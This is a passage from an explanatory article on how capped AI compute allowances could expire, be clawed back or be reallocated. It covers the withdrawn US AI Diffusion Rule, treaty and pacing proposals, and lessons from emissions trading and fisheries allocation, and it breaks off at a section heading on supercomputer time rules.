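# Expiry and Reallocation of Unused AI Compute Allowances

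## What a compute allowance is and why some go unused

Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting the model's numerical parameters using large quantities of data, and then to run the finished model for customers. Both require specialised chips that are expensive and have a concentrated supply chain, which makes compute easier for a government to count than data, talent or ideas. A government, or a group of governments under a treaty, could therefore cap computing power and divide it into shares. Each share would be a compute allowance, which is a right under the cap to use, own or import a stated amount of AI computing power.

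Some holders will not use their full allowance. The authority in charge then has to decide whether the unused part stays with them, expires on a set date, passes to someone else or is cancelled. Regulators of emissions, airport slots, radio spectrum and fisheries have long experience with this decision, but there is almost none for AI compute. No general scheme of tradeable compute allowances appears to be in force anywhere, and the nearest official precedent, a US export rule of January 2025, ended before most of its requirements applied.

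### Three kinds of right

An allowance can cover a yearly flow of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The holder of a flow allowance may perform a set number of FLOP between January and December, on any chips it likes. The unused part is the amount granted minus the amount performed by the end of the year.

A stock allowance lets its holder own or install chips up to a stated total and run them as much or as little as it likes. "Unused" can refer either to headroom, meaning chips the holder was allowed to install but didn't, or to installed chips that sit idle. An authority can cancel headroom on paper, but if it takes back the allowance behind installed chips, somebody has to unplug, sell or ship them.

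The two kinds of right are connected by simple arithmetic. If a holder has N chips, each with a peak speed of p operations a second, and runs them for t seconds at an average fraction u of that peak, the total computation is

F = N × p × u × t.

If 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for a year at 40 per cent of peak, they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10 per cent of peak, they perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴. A firm with these chips fills a stock allowance of 1,000 chips at either rate, but at the lower rate it leaves about three-quarters of a flow allowance of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP unused.

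The last kind of right is a permission for one large training run, which is hard to divide. A developer that never starts the run has not used the permission, but one that stops at 60 per cent of the approved computation leaves a remainder that may be of no value to anyone, because no other developer wants the rest of that particular run. Like a building permit, the permission is also granted under specific conditions (the model's design, the safeguards, the site) that can go out of date while the holder waits.

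### What the cap is for

Whether an unused allowance is a problem depends on why there is a cap. If the cap is meant to limit risk by slowing the development of dangerous systems, leaving compute unused avoids some of that risk. Giving the unused part to a firm more eager to use it raises the total amount of computation, even though the total stays under the cap. Much the same is true of a cap meant to limit energy use, except that idle chips still draw some electricity.

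On a public supercomputer, by contrast, unused time is waste, because taxpayers have already paid for the machine and another research group could have used the hours. Public supercomputing centres therefore take unused time back from projects during the year. Export controls differ from both cases. The exporting government cares about where chips end up and who controls them, but it also has an interest in sales. If an importing country leaves part of its allowance unused, this doesn't harm the government's control over chips, but the exporter's industry loses some revenue.

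A scheme can serve several of these purposes at once, and they will then call for different uses of the unused part of an allowance. The only real rule on record had several such aims.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau wanted to keep the largest clusters of AI chips and the most advanced models out of places where rivals might gain access to them, while letting "validated" foreign users have enough chips for ordinary economic purposes. It required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to every country, then relaxed that requirement according to the destination.

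Eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could keep receiving chips with little more than a certificate of compliance. The Bureau kept its existing strict rules for Macau and a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Most other countries fell in between, and the Bureau created something very like a compute allowance for them.

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. TPP is the measure of chip computing power in US export rules, and it combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip of the time, rates at roughly 15,800 TPP, so the allocation came to about 50,000 such chips. The allocation capped the cumulative total and was not renewed each year, and chips exported before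 2025 did not count towards it. The Bureau would presume in favour of any licence application that fitted under the ceiling, and its policy was to deny applications once a country had reached it. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its allocation raised to as much as double.

Firms applied for licenses, the Bureau added up the TPP it had licensed, and in effect this allocation went to whoever applied first. Nobody in the importing country held the allocation, and the country's government received no certificates that it could distribute, save or sell.

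A large data-centre operator that passed a security review could become a national validated end user, with its own ceiling in each country where it obtained the status. Under a published timetable, that ceiling started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, rose by 316.5 million a quarter to 1.899 billion in early 2026, then rose by about 791 million a quarter to 5.064 billion for 2027, eight times the starting figure and equal to about 320,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these numbers to keep permitted clusters about twelve months behind those it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceilings were separate from the country allocation. The Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose licensed chips count against its host country's allocation only until it gains validated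 status. Validating one company could therefore leave more of the allocation for others in that country.

Companies based in the partner countries could instead apply for a universal status. A company with this status could place up to 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the partner countries, but no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

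Small orders needed no licence. An exporter could send a single final owner up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) in a calendar year with a certificate and a notice to the Bureau. The Bureau added up licensed TPP to track how close a country was to its ceiling, so these orders seem not to have counted towards it, although the rule is not explicit on this.

The rule would have treated unused amounts differently from one part to the next, and the differences look accidental. The small-order limit reset each January, so a buyer would have lost any part not used by the end of December. The ceilings for validated end users applied to the cumulative stock, so unused room would have carried forward even though no clause provided for saving it. A company that installed nothing for two years could still have filled the whole 4.27 billion TPP in the last quarter of 2026.

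Licences for chips under the country allocations generally lasted one year, against the usual four, and a buyer that needed longer had to request it. The Bureau counted the chips it had licensed against a country's allocation, minus any lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. Suppose an importer with a licence for 100 million TPP took delivery of only 40 million before the licence expired. The deductions for lost or resold chips would not cover the other 60 million, which never arrived, and the provisions on allocations contain no clause that returns them to the country's account. Arguably they should not count, since the ceiling is defined as an "installed base", but on a literal reading of the counting method they would have continued to count against the allocation.

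The Bureau reduced the danger at the application stage by requiring a purchase order with every application and generally limiting the licence to the quantity on that order, which makes it harder to reserve allocations on speculation. For the period after 2027, the only commitment was to review allocations every year, with no figures and no provision for carrying over unused allocations.

None of this was tested in practice. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and some security duties were not due until January 2026. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal days before the May date. The rule is therefore a detailed example of how to draft such provisions, but it provides no evidence of how holders behave.

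### Proposals for a wider cap

The schemes that address risk rather than exports are only proposals. The most ambitious is *AI 2040*, a long July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*. In the scenario's main text, titled "Plan A", the United States and China lead an agreement to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, and the signatories make all AI research public. The AI Futures Project presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

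The plan includes a cap-and-trade arrangement for robots and compute. The member countries limit growth in their total production of both to a factor of four a year. By 2032 the United States has a national cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any mix of chips as a number of H100s. Demand exceeds these limits by so much that permits become scarce and expensive, with a robot permit priced at around $200,000. That price implies that permits go to whoever will pay most for them. A firm that has paid for a permit, or could sell one, loses money by leaving it idle, so few permits should go unused through carelessness. Unused permits are more likely to belong to firms with a construction delay or firms that have a reason to keep the permits from others.

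Plan A applies to AI chips, not to computers in general. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the scheme on this ground, noting that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that a person who buys a phone or laptop will never come near the threshold. This narrow scope makes holdings easier to register, but it doesn't settle who decides what holders may do with their chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, finds the plan thin on this question. It argues that the agreement works "solely" as a means of transparency, and that whether a given training practice is allowed then depends on what most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, regard as unsafe. If that reading is fair, a dispute over an idle permit would also end in bargaining, since there would be no settled procedure to appeal to.

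The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has proposed stricter limits. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets two thresholds for training runs. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The parties would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The draft puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new runs of a size that developers had already completed.

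These thresholds limit each run but set no total for all runs together. If the authorities approved, a hundred developers could each train just below 10²⁴ FLOP without reducing what the others may use, so the draft has no shares to reassign. A holder could only leave unused an approval for a particular run. Such approvals should have an end date, because the reasons for granting them may no longer hold a year later.

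Another group of proposals, called "pacing", appeared in the second half of 2026. After more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on the subject, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defined pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability comes into being in a jurisdiction. By November the AI Futures Project had settled on a first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

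The word "allocation" is misleading here, because under both of the following proposals each company would redirect its own resources rather than receive a share of a common total. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would supplement the disclosures with a limit. From January 2027, a company would hold its research on new capabilities to, say, 15 per cent of its compute, which they roughly estimate would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. In their worked illustration, which uses a milder limit, a company cuts capabilities research from about two-thirds of its compute to 20 per cent and shifts most of the difference to serving customers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a related scheme in which developers that cross a risk threshold would have incentives to move resources into applications of existing AI.

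Other writers have proposed systems closer to actual allowances. Bornstein and Bedi propose cap-and-trade for AI, and Christoph proposes permits weighted by risk. None of these proposals seems likely to become law in the United States soon. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump firmly opposes pacing and any binding AI regulation, and that Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto.

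### Why holders leave allowances unused

Allowances probably go unused most often because the firm lacks something else it needs to use them. For example, a firm may receive an allowance for 2027, but its chips arrive late or its finished data centre has no grid connection. The Diffusion Rule's provision for extending a one-year licence suggests that its drafters expected such cases.

Part of an allowance will also go unused if the authority grants more than the holder could ever need. The Diffusion Rule would almost certainly have had this result, since it gave every country in the middle group the same 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, regardless of population or industry. A country with a few small data centres may never reach that limit, though it would tightly constrain a country that hopes to become a regional hub.

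Holders also keep a margin on purpose. A firm that faces a penalty for exceeding its allowance will plan to finish somewhat below it, and a firm that is unsure of next quarter's demand will keep some in reserve. Even an efficient operator has some idle hardware. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure shows 7 per cent of compute idle both before and after the shift away from research. That figure is only illustrative, and nobody has measured how much of a compute allowance goes unused, because no such allowances exist. But detecting a margin that small would require precise measurement. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). They argue that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even when companies try to cheat. If an error of that size applied to idle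 time, an auditor could hardly tell a normal margin from none.

Efficiency gains can also leave allowances unused. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with a given amount of compute quickly become more capable as algorithms and data improve. A firm with a fixed capability target can therefore reach it with less compute each year and finish below its allowance, though many firms will raise their targets instead and use the full amount. The same trend makes saved allowances more powerful. A unit kept for two years will train a more capable model than it would have on the day of issue, so a cap that looks constant in FLOP allows more risk over time.

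Of the reasons allowances go unused, withholding worries competition authorities most. Where allowances are scarce, an incumbent (a firm or country that held allowances or the compute behind them when the scheme began) can profit from leaving one unused because a rival then cannot have it. The idle allowance costs the incumbent little if the authority issued it for free, and it may be worth a great deal if the rival would have taken customers.

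A developer may also leave compute unused for safety reasons. If it finds in testing that a model behaves dangerously, it may halt training for three months and end the year far below its allowance. This is the conduct the authority most wants under a cap meant to limit risk, and taking away the developer's unused share would punish it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that any intervention should avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries", among other tests. They were writing about pacing, but a rule for unused allowances can easily fail the same test.

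### Expiry, clawback and revalidation in an example

Suppose an authority caps compute at 1,000 units a year and issues allowances for that amount each year. The incumbents, Firms A, B and C, receive all of them except a small new-entrant reserve, which is set aside for firms that received nothing at the start. Firm D arrives during the year with no allowances and wants 120 units.

| | Allowance | Used | Unused |
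|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| C | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| New-entrant reserve | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | 340 |

The unused room under the cap is almost three times D's request, but the reserve alone would leave D 70 units short. The reserve and A's surplus together come to only 100 units, so in practice D needs at least 20 from B. If D gets its 120 units, total use rises 18 per cent, from 660 to 780, and stays under the cap. People who value the cap as a way to share a scarce machine will consider that a clear gain, but anyone who values it as a limit on risk has reason to hesitate.

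An allowance expires when it ends on a set date, regardless of what the holder has done with it. If all units expire on 31 December, A loses its 50 and B loses its 240, and no official has to examine anyone's conduct. But D may be no better off, because if the authority issues next year's units by the same formula, B receives another 300 and D again gets none. Expiry of the units leaves B's claim to a share of the cap intact, so a rule has to specify which of the two it ends.

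Clawback means taking away all or part of an allowance because the holder did not use it. It requires a use test, which is a rule for deciding whether an allowance counts as used. If the threshold is 80 per cent, holder A passes because it used 90 per cent of its allowance, and holder B fails because it used only 20 per cent. The authority must then decide whether B loses its full allowance of 300 units, the 240 it did not use, or fewer, and whether the loss lasts for one year or is permanent.

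Revalidation requires the holder to show again that it qualifies for its allowance, perhaps by proving that its data centres are secure, regardless of how much of the allowance it uses. The Diffusion Rule had an element of this, since validated end users needed a new security attestation from an outside assessor every year. B might easily pass such a review and keep all 300 units, whether or not it was using them, while A might fail and lose 500 units even though it had used nine-tenths of them.

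Several of the histories above could explain B's figure of 60. Its grid connection may be a year late, it may have halted a training run that alarmed its engineers, or it may be holding 240 units to keep D out of the market. The usage record is the same in each case, so a clawback based only on that record would take the same amount from B. If the authority also looks into the reasons, it can spare a firm that paused for safety, but a firm that is hoarding then has a strong incentive to call its hoarding a safety pause.

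## Free allocation on past use and how it has gone wrong

Firm B received its renewed grant of 300 units under the allocation formula. That formula determines how many allowances go to firms that have no use for them, before any rule on expiry or clawback applies. In emissions trading and fisheries, authorities have mostly given allowances away for free, and two formulas are common.

### The two formulas

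Under grandfathering, each holder receives a fraction of what it used in the past:

A = γ × H

Here A is the grant, H is the holder's use in a baseline period, and γ (gamma) is a reduction factor, usually between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a firm that used 500 units in the baseline period receives 450. The authority tightens the cap by lowering γ.

Under benchmarking, the grant depends on what the firm produces:

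A = O × B × C

O is output, B is the benchmark (a standard rate of use per unit of output), and C is an assistance factor that the authority can vary from firm to firm. Suppose the benchmark for steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and C is 1. Every mill that makes a million tonnes of steel receives 1.5 million allowances. A mill that emits 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide can sell 300,000 allowances, and one that emits 2 million must buy 500,000.

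*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) surveys how regulators have set these terms. Some benchmarks equal 90 per cent of the average firm's rate, and others are based on the best tenth of producers. Regulators can raise C for a firm that might otherwise move abroad, or lower it for one that broke the rules or behaved as a monopolist. A compute authority could in principle lower C for a firm that kept allowances from its rivals.

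Under grandfathering, the regulator can choose γ so that the grants add up to the cap. Benchmarked grants rise with output, so they add up to the cap only if the regulator scales them all down to fit. The AI Diffusion Rule's flat country allocations followed neither formula.

### The case for incumbents and the case for auctions

The most practical argument for grandfathering is that it wins the support of the firms it caps. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, describe the political support of large emitters as a main purpose of free allocation in the American schemes for sulphur and nitrogen oxides and in the EU Emissions Trading System, a carbon market that opened in 2005. Another argument is fairness. A firm that built a data centre before anyone proposed a cap can't get its money back if the cap leaves the building half empty,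 and a grant close to its past use spares it that loss.

*Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* (Anderson, Arnason and Libecap, 2010) argues that giving fishing rights free to past users can be more efficient than auctioning them. On its account, fishers create much of a fishery's profit themselves, by finding new grounds, improving gear, opening markets and cooperating to protect the stock. Economists who favour auctions tend to treat that profit as a gift of nature, which the state can collect without changing anyone's behaviour. In the paper's model, paying for rights at auction leaves a company poorer, so lenders see a greater risk of default and charge it more. The company then invests less in research and development, and the fishery earns less in later years.

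The best example Anderson and colleagues give is New Zealand's abalone fishery, where divers received tradable shares of the catch in 1986. The value of quota rose from about NZ$33,000 a tonne in 1988 to NZ$320,000 in 1993, while divers brought in specialised boats and began to farm abalone in barrels. But this example compares free tradable rights with open access, and the dispute is over whether to give rights away or auction them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparable fisheries with different allocation methods to test the theory on.

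The argument also applies poorly to compute. Anderson and colleagues expect the effect on borrowing costs to be weaker for large, diversified companies than for small fishing firms, and most of the leading buyers of AI chips are very large. Investment in a fishery can also enlarge the shared stock of fish, whereas an authority that caps compute to limit risk may want to slow extra investment in AI capabilities. Finally, Anderson and colleagues hold that fishing rights work best when they are permanent and secure. If they are right, their case for grandfathering is also a reason not to let unused rights expire.

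An auction needs no baseline of past use, because the allowances go to the firms that will pay most for them. The government can use the revenue to cut more harmful taxes. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) cites Cramton and Kerr's point that an auction also spares officials the political bargaining over a formula. It also cites Rode's study of the initial British allocation of carbon permits, which firms could appeal. Firms with financial ties to members of the House of Commons raised their shares, on average, relative to others.

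The initial allocation of allowances affects who uses them when holders can't trade, as under the Diffusion Rule, because an idle allowance then stays where the formula put it. If firms can trade without cost, allowances end up with whoever values them most, so the initial allocation affects who gets rich but not who uses what. This result, usually credited to the economist Ronald Coase, also assumes that nothing a firm does can change its grant, and much of the trouble with free allocation starts when that assumption fails.

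### Surpluses and windfalls in Europe

In the first phase of the EU system, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave away nearly all the allowances, typically based on past emissions. Nobody knew how well the grants matched emissions until the first verified figures appeared in spring 2006. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, compiled them for 23 member states. Plants had received allowances for 2,087.9 million tonnes and emitted 2,006.6 million, a surplus of 3.9 per cent.

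| | Allocated, 2005 (Mt) | Emitted, 2005 (Mt) | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 4.2% |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | 12.8% |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% |
| Denmark | 37.3 | 26.5 | 29.0% |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 51.1% |
| All 23 states | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | 3.9% |

Traders had expected a shortage. On Monday 24 April 2006 an allowance cost €29.20. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic then announced surpluses, other governments followed, and by Friday the price was €13.35. It later fell almost to zero because holders could not save first-phase allowances for the second phase. A compute market could suffer the same shock, because the authority publishes the cap in advance but learns how much of it firms have used only after auditing their records.

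Ellerman and Buchner warn against treating the whole surplus as over-allocation, a term they reserve for grants above what a plant would have emitted with no scheme. A plant can also have allowances left over because it cut emissions so that it could sell some, or because a warm winter or a lost contract reduced its output. Lithuania's surplus is hard to explain without over-allocation, since only three of its plants ran short. Denmark's first-year surplus was inflated because the country handed out 40 per cent of its three-year total that year. If it had spread the allowances evenly, the surplus would have been about 15 per cent.

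The size of the surplus across the whole system is fairly well established. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), the published version of the same paper, put it at about 3 per cent for 2005 and 2006 together. It is less certain how much of the surplus came from over-allocation. *Is the EU ETS working?*, a trade-press article in Energy Risk, attributed it mainly to generous allocation, on the grounds that emissions rose about 1 per cent in 2006 and more than 60 million tonnes of allowances were still left over.

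Regulators could have adjusted each plant's allowances afterwards to match what it turned out to need. Ellerman and Buchner point out that this would have removed at least some of the incentive to cut emissions, since a plant that cut them would have lost the allowances it no longer needed. The same objection applies to taking unused compute allowances from a firm that has learned to do its work with fewer chips.

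The windfall profits had a different cause and would have arisen even if the grants had matched emissions exactly. A power company that burns coal uses up allowances it could have sold, so they are a cost of generating electricity even if the company got them free. Sijm and colleagues calculated that an allowance price of €20 a tonne adds about €17 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and €9.60 to one from gas. Companies include this cost in the price they ask, and the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. Sijm and colleagues estimated that 60 to 100 per cent of the carbon cost reached wholesale prices in Germany and the Netherlands, so customers were paying for allowances that the companies had received free.

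Sijm and colleagues used a model of the power market in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to estimate the profit from free allocation at €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion. They present these figures as an order of magnitude because the model is static and does not account for new power stations. Estimates by several methods for the Netherlands alone ranged from €300 million to €600 million a year.

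Sijm and colleagues cite a consultancy report on British power companies, which received free allowances for 134 million tonnes but emitted 157 million and had to buy the rest. The report estimates that the companies still gained £800 million a year, and that they would have broken even with free allowances for only 45 million tonnes, about a third of what they got. A government that wants to protect sunk investment can therefore give out far fewer free allowances than past use would suggest, at least where firms can pass the cost on to customers.

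Auctions would not have removed every windfall. In the version of the model with perfect competition and fixed demand, generators would have gained €5.9 billion even if they had bought all their allowances, because nuclear plants sold power at the higher price and had no emissions to pay for. In the versions where large companies used their market power, this part of the gain disappeared. A compute cap would probably have similar winners. If it made AI services more expensive, a firm with unusually efficient chips or models would earn more on each sale, regardless of how the authority distributed the allowances.

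### The race to build a record

Firms that expect a grant in proportion to past use have a reason to use more before the baseline period ends. Corbett Grainger, an economist quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (2023), calls this a "race to allocations". This race can make things worse than if nobody had proposed a cap.

Suppose one year's use sets the grants for the following five years, γ is 0.9, an allowance is worth p each year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. An extra unit used in the baseline year then earns 0.9 allowances in each of the five years, worth a total of 3.4p at the start of that period. A firm would gain by running its chips on worthless calculations if the electricity and wear cost less than that. Averaging the baseline over four years cuts the reward for each extra unit to about 0.85p, but the firm can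 then earn that reward in each of the four years.

Costello and Grainger modelled the effect with satellite records of 4,898 firms that fish on the high seas. When the simulated firms expected grandfathering, fish stocks and overall welfare ended substantially lower than with no regulation. The simulated market doesn't exist, and there is less direct evidence from real schemes. Costello and Grainger note that the EU announced its carbon market in 2001 and based its first free allowances on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which gave companies a motive and time to inflate their emissions. They offer this as an anecdote and do not show that companies did so. They also cite firmer evidence from a later EU rule that required plants to reach a minimum level of activity to qualify for free allowances. Branger and colleagues found that firms strategically raised their output to meet that minimum.

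Competing for a free allocation can also use up the benefit of receiving it. *Strategic Behaviour of Polluters During the Transition from Standard-Setting to Permits Trading* (Sartzetakis, Laplante and Xepapadeas, 1997) found that when polluters anticipate free permits, their efforts to secure them can reduce or even eliminate the bias in the distribution.

The standard remedy, which Nash recommends in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, is to choose a baseline period that ended before anyone announced the scheme. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works. Such markets are now so familiar that firms may anticipate one long before the announcement, and the authority may have no measurements from the earlier period. Both difficulties apply to compute. Proposals for caps have been public for some time, and no authority holds audited records of how much computation each firm has performed.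 The compute disclosures that Lifland and others propose would create such records, but firms that suspected their disclosures might become a baseline would have a reason to report as much use as they could.

As a remedy, Costello and Grainger propose "reverse grandfathering", in which firms still receive free allowances but get more of them if they used less in the past. Under a compute cap meant to limit risk, this would reward firms for using less compute in the years before the cap. But it would give the fewest allowances to the firms with the most data centres, and winning their consent was the main reason for free allocation.

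### When this year's use sets next year's grant

A fixed baseline at least stops rewarding heavy use once the baseline period ends. Some schemes instead recalculate the grant at regular intervals from recent activity, a practice called updating. This seems to solve the problem of idle allowances. In the example with Firms A, B and C, a grant of 0.9 times this year's use would give Firm B 54 units next year instead of 300, leaving the authority 406 of its 1,000 units for Firm D and others. No official would have to apply a use test or ask Firm B why it left units unused.

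The trouble is what updating does to the price of using a unit. Let p be the market price of an allowance, r the yearly interest rate, and γ the number of allowances a holder receives next year for each one it uses now. A holder that uses a unit gives up p, because it could have sold the allowance. A year later it receives γ allowances, which are worth γp at that time and γp/(1+r) today. The net price of using the unit is therefore

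p − γp/(1+r) = p(1 − γ/(1+r)).

With γ at 0.9 and r at 10 per cent, this comes to about 0.18p. If an allowance costs $100, a holder that uses it gives up $100 and gets back a claim worth about $82, so it will use the allowance for anything that earns more than about $18 after running costs. Under a fixed baseline, it would sell the allowance unless using it earned at least $100 after running costs.

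A longer averaging period barely helps. If the grant depends on average use over the last two years, each unit used brings 0.45 allowances in each of the next two years, and the net price rises only to 0.22p. Rising allowance prices lower the net price, because each future allowance is then worth more than the one used up. With the same γ and r, the net price falls to zero if holders expect the allowance price to rise by 22 per cent a year. If they expect a faster rise, they gain by using a unit even if the work is worthless.

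Updating raises the market price of allowances but leaves the cap intact, since firms still can't use more allowances than exist. If all users earn future grants on the same terms, each will pay for the future grant as well as the present use, and the price rises to about five and a half times its level under a fixed baseline. A newcomer whose use doesn't yet count towards a grant has to pay that same price for the present use alone, so a rule intended to free allowances for entrants may price them out.

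The effect is cruder where holders may not sell, because an allowance left over in December is then useful to its holder only for earning next year's grant, and running almost any job will do that. By contrast, a firm that halts a training run for safety reasons loses part of its next grant. If it would normally use 400 units but uses 300 because of the pause, its next grant is 270 units instead of 360.

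Power companies in Europe seem to have understood this early. Sijm and colleagues list several reasons why a generator might not add the full carbon price to its bids. One is that the generator expects updating, so producing more now could earn it more allowances in a later phase.

Benchmarking does less damage, provided the regulator measures output well and keeps it separate from the thing under the cap. A steel mill with an updated benchmark has a reason to make more steel, because each tonne of steel brings more allowances next year. But it still pays the full price for every extra tonne of carbon it emits, so it still has a reason to produce cleanly.

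### A cap-and-trade scheme for AI

Bornstein and Bedi have made the most detailed proposal for applying these formulas to AI. They want to make AI companies more efficient, to reduce emissions and to help academics and small firms that can't afford large clusters. Their scheme covers inference (running finished models for customers) but not training, because they fear that limiting all computation would be unrealistic and would harm research. It is therefore of little use to a government worried about what the next training run will produce.

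Bornstein and Bedi propose giving free yearly allowances of electrical power for inference to any company that performs more than a set number of FLOP. They reject auctions because companies might relocate to avoid the cost, a risk they call "AI leakage". A company could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, with no stated limit on the amount or the time. It would face heavy penalties for exceeding its allowances. They hope efficient start-ups would support themselves partly by selling allowances to wasteful rivals.

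They support the scheme with a short model. A company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of 1/xᵏ from imperfect performance, which shrinks as x grows, and pays a running cost of a per FLOP. It does best at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With trading, each FLOP it uses is one it could have sold at price b, so the cost per FLOP becomes a + b and the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

This is smaller for any positive b. If k is 1 and the allowance price equals the running cost, use falls by 29 per cent.

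The result depends on taking b as given. In a real market the price depends on the number of allowances and the demand for them, but the model does not require sales to equal purchases. If the authority gave out more allowances than companies wanted, as several European governments did, b would drop towards zero and so would the reduction. The model also covers only one year, so it leaves out the banking that the scheme permits, and it treats each company's grant as a fixed number.

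That last simplification hides a serious problem, because the scheme's grant is not fixed. Bornstein and Bedi use the benchmarking formula with FLOP as the measure of output and power per FLOP as the benchmark, and they cite the EU's two-year rolling average as one way to measure output. A company that performs more FLOP this year would then receive more allowances later. For a company exactly at the benchmark, with C equal to 1, each FLOP used earns the right to one more, which is updating with γ equal to 1.

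The results below come from their model, using the net price from the previous section and grants based on the year before. The assumptions are again that k is 1, b equals a, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

| Company's power per FLOP | FLOP earned next year for each FLOP used | Net price of an allowance | Change in FLOP used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below the benchmark | 1.25 | −0.14b | +8% |
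| At the benchmark | 1.00 | 0.09b | −4% |
| 20% above the benchmark | 0.83 | 0.24b | −10% |

The average company would barely cut its use, and an efficient one would perform more computation than it would without the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies improve, and expect total FLOP to fall with it. But if chips and the benchmark improve at the same rate, each company's grant still covers as many FLOP as the company performed before.

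The scheme would still reward companies for buying chips that use less power per operation, but not for needing fewer operations. A company that found a way to answer the same questions with half the FLOP would halve its measured output and, in time, its allowances. Yet Bornstein and Bedi admire this kind of efficiency in the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which they credit with matching leading models at a fraction of the cost by activating only part of the model at a time and compressing its working memory. Small firms may not gain much from the scheme, since low power per FLOP comes largely from owning the newest chips.

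A better measure of output would count what customers receive. Counting tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, would encourage padded answers, and counting questions answered would give a one-line reply as much weight as an hour of programming. Revenue is harder to inflate, but a benchmark in FLOP per dollar would favour whoever charges most. Steel output is much easier to measure, because a tonne of a given grade is worth about the same from any mill.

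### Why a compute baseline ages quickly

Europe's regulators could base free allocation on emissions from a few years earlier because power stations and steelworks change slowly, but AI capacity changes much faster. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a three-year-old baseline would equal only about 7 per cent of current use. The estimate covers the largest training runs, not whole companies, but computation has probably grown faster than energy use because newer chips do more with each unit of energy.

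An old baseline does harm when firms grow at different rates. If they all grew at the same rate, the authority could raise γ and leave the shares unchanged. Suppose one company used 100 units in the baseline year and has doubled its use every year since, while a smaller one used 10 and has quadrupled its use every year. Three years later they would use 800 and 640 units, but under a cap of 1,000 the old baseline gives them 909 and 91. The first company has 109 units it can't use while the second is short by 549, even though neither has hoarded units or made a bad forecast. A company founded after the baseline year would receive nothing.

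The remedies conflict. A more recent baseline fits current needs better but gives firms more time to inflate their records. Updating the baseline every year would keep the shares current but remove almost all of a firm's reason to economise.

An authority could instead fix the baseline once and lower γ on a published timetable, say from 0.9 to 0.6, then 0.3 and then zero. Firms would still have had a reason to rush to use more compute before the scheme began, but a weaker one, since these grants would be worth only about 1.5p for each unit of recorded use, against 3.4p for five years at 0.9. Once the scheme began, nothing a holder did could change its grant, so it would face the full price p for every unit it used. Incumbents would have a few years to recover their investment. The scheme's terms would state from the start when their claim ended, which should also leave less room for dispute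 over whether they had acquired a lasting legal right.

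## Taking back what is not used

Even a well-designed formula leaves some allowances idle. A clawback lets the authority recover some of these while another firm still has time to use them. Public supercomputing centres have used such rules to ration computing time for at least twenty years.

### The ALCC rule and its relatives

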